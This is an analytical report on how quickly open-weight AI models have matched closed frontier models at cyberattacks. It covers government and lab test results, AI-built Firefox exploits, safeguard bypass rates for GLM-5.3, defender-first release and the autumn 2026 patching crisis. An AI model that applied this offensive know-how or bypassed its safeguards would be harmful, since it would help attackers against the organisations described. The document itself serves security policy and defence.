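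AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. It also had far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treated the ranges as weaker evidence. Overall, it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not optimized its setup for them.

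The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Models compared | Range run of 100 million tokens | Task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Repeated runs help only with steps that the model sometimes gets right.

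### Kimi K3 and exploits

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models.

The gap was widest in writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading models reached it on an average of 20.

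K3 came closer on "The Last Ones". It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The completed attack and the average give different estimates of the lag. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish only three months before K3 came out, but K3's average was close to the 16 steps that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which was five months older than K3. TechInformed noted that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate how far K3 was behind the leaders.

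The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was weaker at exploits than on general tests. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attacks, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of attacks. This explanation is speculation about how Moonshot trained K3. If it is right, safeguards on closed models limit direct misuse and also make open-weight models lag further behind.

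### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to withhold its weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. This short defender-first release gave the partners time to examine GLM-5.3, but not to fix many of the vulnerabilities it could find. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their strongest cyber models.

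Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 ended the period it had been preparing defenders for. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and benefits when safeguards look important, but AISI had also found that recent open models had safeguards that were easy to bypass.

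Epoch AI's estimate is less alarming. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. This puts it level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both accounts could be right, since a model might write complete exploits, as Mythos Preview did, and still score below Mythos Preview on a broad set of tests. The security laboratory Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, though it was the strongest open model the laboratory had tested. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

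Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla's security fixes appear in the browser's public code before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours to build attacks from those fixes. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

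Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project, including setting up a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw revealed by a fix with one Mozilla didn't know about. Epoch AI reported the second flaw, and Mozilla patched it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 of computing.

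Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla remove hundreds of flaws from Firefox, but a weaker open model could still find a way to exploit the browser. Mozilla had used its early access more thoroughly than almost anyone, so the result suggests that a head start offers only limited protection.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

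That policy still allowed it to match a closed model from a few months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two in December on three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Range | Main difficulty | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
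|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus software on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside the network, with no login | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, but once reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No planted route into the network | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

With so few attempts, one extra success means little, but K3.1 Pro was clearly not far behind. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but didn't need to change K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks. A successful run of K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success on the first range.

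K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. But K3.1 Pro could do much more than earlier open models, because it had caught up with models released after the jump in April.

Moonshot's precautions therefore did not stop K3.1 Pro from attacking networks, perhaps because much of that work is ordinary programming and planning. They may have had more effect on its ability to write exploits, which AISI did not test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced that ability.

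### Why the estimates differ

The estimates depend first on the type of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks but nearly seven on a long attack. K3 occasionally finished an attack on a weakly defended network but could not complete a single Chrome exploit. No single number describes the lag for all of these abilities, and the lag that matters most to defenders is the one for attacks that threaten their own systems. A company with a poorly secured office network may have less time than the makers of Chrome before open-weight models become a threat to it.

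Testers also disagree about whether open models lag more in cybersecurity than elsewhere. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, compared with six to seven months for cyber abilities. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in cybersecurity but six months overall.

The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. Counting to the release of the weights instead of the hosted model adds about two weeks for GLM-5.3 and 11 days for K3.1 Pro, if Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The starting date matters more. AISI counted from the June release of Mythos 5, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and that model had done better than Mythos 5 on one of AISI's earlier ranges. If the two Mythos models are treated as equals, K3.1 Pro was six and a half months behind, which is within Epoch AI's estimate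 for GLM-5.3.

Attackers who have a model's weights also need the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill four specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Just storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 35 such chips, so a lone attacker would probably rent access from a hosting company. The host could monitor the work and cut the attacker off, though no provider stopped Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

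Finally, even the newer ranges had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm. If closed models are better at avoiding detection, these tests understate the lag. A harder range can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear on an easier one. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

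### What is left of the Mythos Preview head start

Glasswing's public head start began on 7 April, and rivals took it away in stages:

| Date | Days after 7 April | Alternative to Mythos Preview | What it offered attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | AISI reports its results for GPT-5.5 | Nearly the same skill at network attacks, but behind safeguards |
| 27 July | 111 | Planned date for Kimi K3's weights | An occasional complete attack on a weak network, but no full Chrome exploits |
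| About 28 August | 143 | GLM-5.3's weights | Complete exploits, including some for Firefox |
| 4 November | 211 | Planned date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Network attacks at the level of Mythos 5 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. That was true of hosted models, but attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. They had no open-weight substitute for Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits until late August at the earliest.

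Counting AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April gives a period from 7 August to 7 November. The weights of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro were both released in that period. AISI had warned that its July figures might not predict how quickly open models would match the April jump, but in this case they did.

By December, defenders had little of their original head start left. Attackers had access to an open model that could break into small corporate networks about as well as Mythos 5 could. Defenders may still have had an advantage in the hardest exploits, since GLM-5.3 had failed against Chrome.

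The chosen defenders had newer models by then, so they had a head start on different abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model will match it between early January and early April 2027. AISI expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open weights during 2027. The lag could grow if Chinese developers release less, because it depends heavily on what a few companies choose to publish.

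### Whether substitutes make restriction pointless

Some critics, including the security writer Joshua Saxe, think developers and governments are restricting the wrong models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that cybercrime is an economy of people who sell access, move money and trade tools, and that no single task limits most of it. Criminals could therefore gain more from a private model that helps with many tasks than from one that excels at writing exploits. He imagines a criminal checking on a team of AI agents from time to time.

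GLM-5.2 usually stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones", but it was working alone. This doesn't refute Saxe's argument, because the criminal he describes could step in when an agent got stuck. If Saxe is right, restricting Mythos Preview did little against ordinary cybercrime, though it could still have protected people from attackers who needed new exploits.

Tom Uren, a columnist for Lawfare, objected to restriction more generally. He wrote that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies. He agreed with a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United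 States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

K3.1 Pro is still much too large to run on an ordinary desktop computer, but Uren is probably right that attackers will eventually get these abilities. Defender-first release only has to delay them long enough for defenders to make repairs. Restriction would be pointless if attackers already had an equal substitute on the first day. In April, that was partly true of finding flaws but not of writing exploits.

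Restriction can also do harm when closed models refuse to help defenders, as happened when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. This is a good reason to give more defenders access to a closed model as open ones catch up, but a weaker reason to have given everyone the model in April, when attackers would also have gained a better tool for writing exploits.

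The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues point to the vulnerabilities that Glasswing's members found before attackers had comparable models. But the delay helped Firefox's users far more than it helped users of the many open-source programs whose reported flaws still had no known patch in November.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and that more than a month later there was little public evidence of unusual harm. He expected more incidents, with the pace picking up gradually rather than changing suddenly. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert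 (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software.

Lambert still thought people had exaggerated the danger, partly because finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker with a Firefox exploit also has to get people to visit the page that contains it. But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what would have happened in April. Attackers may have needed more than a month to put the new model to use. Defenders had also had access to Mythos Preview for nearly five months by then, so the calm could mean that the danger was small or that the head start had helped.

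## Patching in the autumn of 2026

By September 2026 the first members of Project Glasswing had been using Mythos-class models for at least five months. Commey writes that anyone reviewing a defender-first release would need to measure how quickly the chosen defenders deploy their protections and how much of the world's software they cover. Some evidence on both appeared that autumn, most of it indirect.

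### Gold Eagle

The US government's main attempt to speed up repairs was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports that the White House announced on 14 July under the June executive order. The Treasury runs it with help from CISA. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its other members as the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Cyber Director.

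Reports arrive through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinated disclosure. Software removes duplicates and uses AI to analyse and rank the reports, then passes them to CERT/CC, which may raise them with the vendor. The White House also wants Gold Eagle to advise federal agencies and companies on what to fix first, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one.

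A month after the launch, the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse would work. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported doubts from people in the field. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse that checked findings and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also worried that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, considered the worry about false reports somewhat outdated because people had become much better at using Mythos and similar models. He thought the government would be more useful in telling people about flaws and what to do about them.

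Companies may also be reluctant to report flaws. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said it was unclear what legal protection a company would get for voluntarily reporting a flaw, especially one without a fix. Foreign vendors may also be cautious because the NSA is a member.

Finders can also report vulnerabilities elsewhere. IBM and Red Hat launched a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena. CISA planned to launch its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and CERT/CC told users that they would have to use it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. Most finders will probably still contact the vendor or maintainer first, so Gold Eagle will receive only a small share of the vulnerabilities that AI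 finds.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. As of early December, the government did not appear to have published how many reports the clearinghouse had received or how many had led to patches. Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

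### How long repairs took

The time between finding a flaw and patching it is known only for a few groups of flaws. Anthropic's figure of two weeks for severe open-source flaws covers only those that maintainers had already patched. Google's security company Mandiant said in March that patches came seven days after exploits on average, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That average can include only exploited flaws, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw. But it does mean that attackers exploited many of these flaws before users could install a patch.

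Users had a little time to patch other flaws before attackers exploited them. A researcher at Searchlight Cyber used a version of GPT-5.6 to find a serious flaw in the core of WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25. Code demonstrating the flaw was circulating within hours of the patch, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in less than two days. GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code, patched a flaw on 17 August, and attackers were exploiting it about two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*.

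Installation is the least measured stage of patching. Nobody seems to have published the share of affected systems that had the patch after a day, a week and a month for the major flaws of the autumn. The available evidence is mostly descriptive. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security said that very large organisations were patching PHP immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses lacked the budget to do so. OffSeq, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, described most PHP installations as unpatched, but a single snapshot cannot show how quickly they were being patched.

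The number of published vulnerabilities was growing quickly. By May, Epoch AI's count of severe reports had more than tripled compared with 2025. By late October, Lambert was pointing to a chart of exponential growth that he expected to take a long time to level off. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reported that speakers at the 2026 RSAC security conference warned that the public catalogue that gives each flaw its CVE number was buckling under AI-driven threats, outdated infrastructure and disputes over funding.

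Many of the newly published flaws are old, so a rising count doesn't mean that software is getting worse. But each flaw adds a patch that every organisation using the software has to test and install. A hospital can therefore fall behind even when its vendors patch every flaw. If it can install 20 patches a month and they go from releasing 15 to releasing 45, its backlog grows by 25 a month.

### The maintainers' share of the work

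PHP's maintainers were among the busiest that autumn. On 21 October they fixed two critical flaws in all four versions they still supported, and their security team prepared minimal fixes for three older versions. They then had to warn users about another flaw before they had a patch for it. It affected only servers with an unusual combination of settings, so they told users to switch off one feature in the meantime.

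On 19 November, PHP's developers released patches for another critical flaw, phpAfterShell, which the security company Depthfirst said it had found and reported. The Hacker News' *phpAfterShell Explained* (2026) noted that servers updated in October remained vulnerable until their owners installed the November release. Administrators who had patched PHP promptly in October therefore had to update it again four weeks later.

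For curl, the main burden was sorting reports. Anthropic's scanning service sent 45, and someone had to read them all to find five low-severity flaws. Only four of the reports were useless, though, which supports Lorenc's view that false alarms have become less of a problem.

Anthropic's help for open-source projects consisted mostly of computing credits, which don't provide reviewers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet came closer to offering staff.

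GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reached a similar conclusion after working with 50 projects. According to a newsletter from the security company Pixee, AI helped maintainers sort reports faster, but they still had to use their own judgment and take responsibility for what they released. Around the same time, attackers compromised arrayref, a small package for the programming language Rust, and added a component that ran malicious code when programmers built software with the package. A careful reviewer might have prevented this, but searching arrayref for accidental mistakes beforehand would not have.

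### "Black October"

In late October, people in the security industry began calling the month "Black October", after a run of critical disclosures that included flaws in PHP and GitLab. The PHP flaws, called PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. They lie in how PHP handles memory when an error interrupts a web request, and they let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, estimated that they affected 70% of the internet. Even a page that only prints a greeting could be vulnerable, because the fault is in PHP itself.

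Researchers at OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Calif found and reported the PHP flaws, according to The Hacker News. Wiz said AI had played a major role both in finding them and in building exploits. The faulty code was more than ten years old. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported Wiz's estimate that one researcher with frontier models did in a week what would have taken an elite team months.

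The protections that the finders, PHP's maintainers and security companies prepared in advance were close to what supporters of defender-first release hope for, but the secret did not last long enough:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Security companies' sensors record the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, and mass activity begins soon afterwards |
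| 22 October | Planned date for disclosing the details |
| 24 October | A researcher reports successful attacks on honeypots, which are decoy servers |
| 26 October | CISA confirms exploitation |
| 29 October | CISA's deadline for federal agencies to protect their systems |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes attempts on 17 October, three days before the known leak. The attackers may have heard about the flaws from an earlier leak or found them independently. If they found the flaws independently, stricter secrecy among the defenders would not have stopped them, and only an earlier patch would have helped.

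It is also unclear how much damage the attackers did. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that, as of 27 October, researchers had not seen the mass exploitation they had feared. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. The protections companies had prepared may have limited the damage. The exploits may also have been hard to use on ordinary servers, or the successful attackers may have stayed hidden.

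PHP's own patches did not reach everyone who needed them. At least one of the flaws affected every release since PHP 5.4, but PHP's security team prepared no patches for versions older than 7.4. Many companies also build PHP into other products, whose users have to wait for those companies to issue a patch. Five days after PHP released its patches, Cisco had identified several affected products and was still checking others, while Oracle was still adding to its list.

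OffSeq described the GitLab flaw in the October wave as a critical flaw that let attackers run code remotely. GitLab patched the flaw, which is not the one attackers exploited in August. It is unclear who found it, whether they used AI, or whether anyone exploited it before the patch, so it adds to the count of serious disclosures but provides little evidence about whether the head start worked.

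### The rise in attacks

Companies that help victims of break-ins were also under pressure. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported that Sygnia, an Israeli company, reached full capacity on 29 October after an Asian client, an American ransomware victim, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses called at the same time. Sygnia turned away as many companies that day as in the first half of the year, and counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier. But EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reported that some other firms stayed near the previous year's level, so Sygnia's experience may not have been typical.

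On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that these attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

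Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. Observers think many of these breaches involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. Such a warning doesn't measure how much the threat has grown.

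### Backlog, better tools or more reporting

One explanation for the rise in disclosures in autumn 2026 is that defenders had used AI to find a backlog of old flaws, and the fixes were now coming out. Lambert thought the reported strain on incident responders looked like "the system working". The backlog explanation fits PHP2Shell, which researchers found and reported through the usual channels. It doesn't explain why Sygnia had three times as many attacks to deal with, because a patched flaw doesn't normally produce a victim who needs help.

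Another explanation is that attackers had gained better tools. The British agency's account is the most direct evidence for this because it describes what the attackers were using. The timing also fits, since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August and the agency dated the rise from September. But attackers were also buying access to closed models, and the agency did not attribute the rise to any one model. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. CrowdStrike sells protection against such hackers, but its forecast agrees with what the British agency had already seen.

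Increased reporting could also explain part of the rise. After weeks of headlines, more companies look for intruders and more of them report what they find. A break-in at one supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file separate reports. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described responders dealing with false alarms as well as attacks and new vulnerabilities, so judging by their workload would overstate the number of real break-ins.

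These explanations can all be partly true, and better data could help separate them. If defenders were only clearing a backlog, patches would rise while break-ins stayed flat. If companies were only reporting more, ransom payments and hours of lost service would rise much less than reports. The evidence so far suggests that the backlog explains much of the rise in disclosures and that better tools explain a good part of the rise in attacks. Increased reporting probably inflated both counts, by an unknown amount.

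If the British agency is right about prevention, most of the autumn's victims needed stronger logins, prompt updates and separated networks, and would have gained little from early access to a powerful model. Some security professionals had similarly argued in September, in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), that established security methods could largely control the threat from AI agents. Defender-first release is meant for undiscovered flaws, but many organisations are still vulnerable to attacks that known methods can stop.

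### Without a comparison group

These figures cannot show whether the defenders' head start prevented attacks. Attacks rose after months of early access, but they might have risen more without it. The figures also cannot show how much of the rise AI caused, because nobody can observe the same autumn without the new models. Lambert mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but warned that the industry had suffered such thefts long before AI could help with them.

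A fairer test would compare organisations that had early access with similar ones that did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious break-ins rose from 40 in the spring to 60 in the autumn at 200 members of a programme, and from 20 to 50 at 200 comparable outsiders. The members had more break-ins in both periods, perhaps because they are more attractive targets, but their total grew more slowly. If it had grown by 150%, as the outsiders' did, it would have reached 100, so early access might have prevented about 40 break-ins.

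Even this estimate could be too high or too low. It would be too high if attackers switched from the members to the outsiders, or if the members had better security teams and would have coped better anyway. It would be too low if the outsiders also installed patches produced by the members' searches, as every Firefox user does.

Comparing programs might work better than comparing organisations. A researcher could take open-source projects of similar size, age and popularity, and count how many flaws attackers exploited in those that Anthropic or OpenAI searched early and in those they searched months later. An AI developer could make the comparison much stronger by choosing at random which of several equally important projects to search first. If it cannot search them all at once, it has to choose some order anyway.

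### Anthropic's plan for infrastructure operators

On 8 October, shortly before the PHP disclosures, Anthropic announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to companies that already protect power grids, water utilities and similar systems. Those companies then find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Anthropic said Glasswing had shown how quickly AI can find vulnerabilities and how hard it is to verify and repair them, according to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026).

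The first partners include Rockwell Automation and Hitachi, which make industrial equipment, and Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise in securing it. Others are large consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. This closely follows IAPS's recommendation for operators that cannot run a model themselves. An equipment maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while a consultancy has to repeat much of its work at each site.

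Anthropic did not say whether the partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. A partner that has to cover its own costs will probably serve its largest customers first and small utilities later. It is also unclear how the partners will test and install fixes without interrupting service. Where a patch has to wait for planned maintenance, an engineer on site can at least block outside connections to the equipment or watch for signs of an attack.

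At the same time, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for open-source projects. It periodically scans the projects that join and sends them reports that explain how an attacker could exploit each flaw and suggest a fix. Nobody checks the reports before they reach the maintainers, so volunteers have to do it. The infrastructure programme, by contrast, provides people to help operators who cannot do the repairs alone.

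## Two mathematical models of the defender-only period

Two papers from July 2026 use mathematical models to calculate what a head start for defenders should achieve under stated assumptions. Models are useful here because nobody can observe how the autumn of 2026 would have gone without the head start. Landolt and colleagues work out how long a laboratory should keep a new AI model from attackers while defenders write patches and users install them. Commey asks how much this delays attackers who can get a comparable AI model elsewhere. Both papers model the release of a tool that attackers and defenders can use, whereas Arora and colleagues modelled disclosure deadlines for a single flaw that the vendor already knew about.

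### A race between a patch and an exploit

The laboratory moves first in Landolt and colleagues' game. It can release its model to everyone at once, give it to defenders immediately and to attackers some weeks later, or keep it from both. Attackers use the previous model while they wait.

A defender and an attacker then compete for 48 one-week rounds. Each side takes one action per round, which succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the AI model that side uses. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and use patch diffing. Once the patch ships, users install it at a steady rate, which better AI doesn't increase. They finish after nine rounds, because the average repair time in the software sector is about 63 days, according to industry data.

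These are the chances of success in each round for the two models that matter most here:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step that succeeds with probability p each round takes 1/p rounds on average, just as rolling a six takes six rolls. If both sides have Mythos Preview and there is only one flaw, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to build an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus one round to ship the patch, or about 10.2 rounds, so the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch.

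If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds. The patch now ships about 11 days before the exploit is ready.

That lead is small, because only about 17% of users have installed the patch when the exploit is ready, but it still prevents a lot of harm. Suppose one unit of harm is a week in which every user is exposed to a working exploit, and the averages are treated as certain. With Mythos Preview on both sides, all users are exposed for 3.1 weeks, and then an average of half are exposed for another nine, for a total of 7.6 units. If the attacker uses Opus 4.6 instead, the total is about 3.1 units.

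The full calculation gives a smaller benefit, partly because it includes luck and patch diffing. An attacker with Mythos Preview has an 8% chance of finding the flaw and building an exploit within two weeks, and an attacker with Opus 4.6 still has a 3% chance.

### Why giving both sides a better model doesn't help

The same arithmetic shows how the race changes when both sides get each new model at the same time:

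| Model on both sides | Rounds to an exploit | Rounds to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

When both sides have GPT-4o, the defender usually ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit. By Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker is ahead, and the lead grows with each later model. The early rows are rough, because GPT-4o's 4% chance of building an exploit could plausibly be 2% or 6%. The trend is still plausible, because attackers have fewer steps to complete and their chance of building an exploit has grown faster than the defender's chance of writing or testing a patch.

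In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders' overall losses almost unchanged. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race. Defenders in the game benefit from having a better AI model than the attacker.

### The 168-day result

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy was to give defenders the new model 24 rounds (168 days) early, which lowered the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 throughout lowered it only slightly more, to 0.26.

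The figure of 168 days depends on two assumptions. The first is that there are two vulnerabilities, of which each side can act on only one per round. With a single vulnerability, the best period was 12 rounds, or 84 days. The second is that each week of delay causes the laboratory a loss equal to a twentieth of the damage from one fully exposed vulnerability. No public data support that value, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values, and the best period became shorter as the loss increased. They say their results identify a good strategy, not a precise duration.

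Their other findings depend less on the length of the period. The chances of writing and testing a patch had the largest effect on attacks and on defenders' losses. Patch diffing stopped mattering when all users installed a patch within about 16 days. A laboratory could therefore do a lot of good by helping defenders test and install patches, even if it could not extend the head start.

### Probabilities from a panel of language models

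The probabilities in this model are estimates from five copies of GPT-5.1, and nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues had the copies play the roles of a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. The copies read benchmark results and developers' reports, then estimated how often each step would succeed in a week.

The procedure comes from *Scalable Delphi* (2026) by Lorenz and Fritz, who also worked on the release model. It imitates the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of one another's views and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz tested it by hiding known results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asking panels to predict them. Panels running on the two leading AI models they tried were fairly accurate, with an average error of about 4.5 to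 6 percentage points.

But a weekly success rate against real software is harder to predict from benchmark scores than another benchmark score is. On one benchmark, the largest prediction error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Mythos Preview was in a similar position because it was the strongest model on the list.

The panel's agreement is also weak evidence that it was right. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, different roles on the same model differed by 0.5 points after discussion, while the same role on different models differed by 4.4 points. Landolt and colleagues tested their result by varying their probabilities 150 times, and early access for defenders was still the best policy in 95% of the runs for Mythos Preview. They based the amount of variation on disagreement among copies of one model, so the test probably understates the uncertainty.

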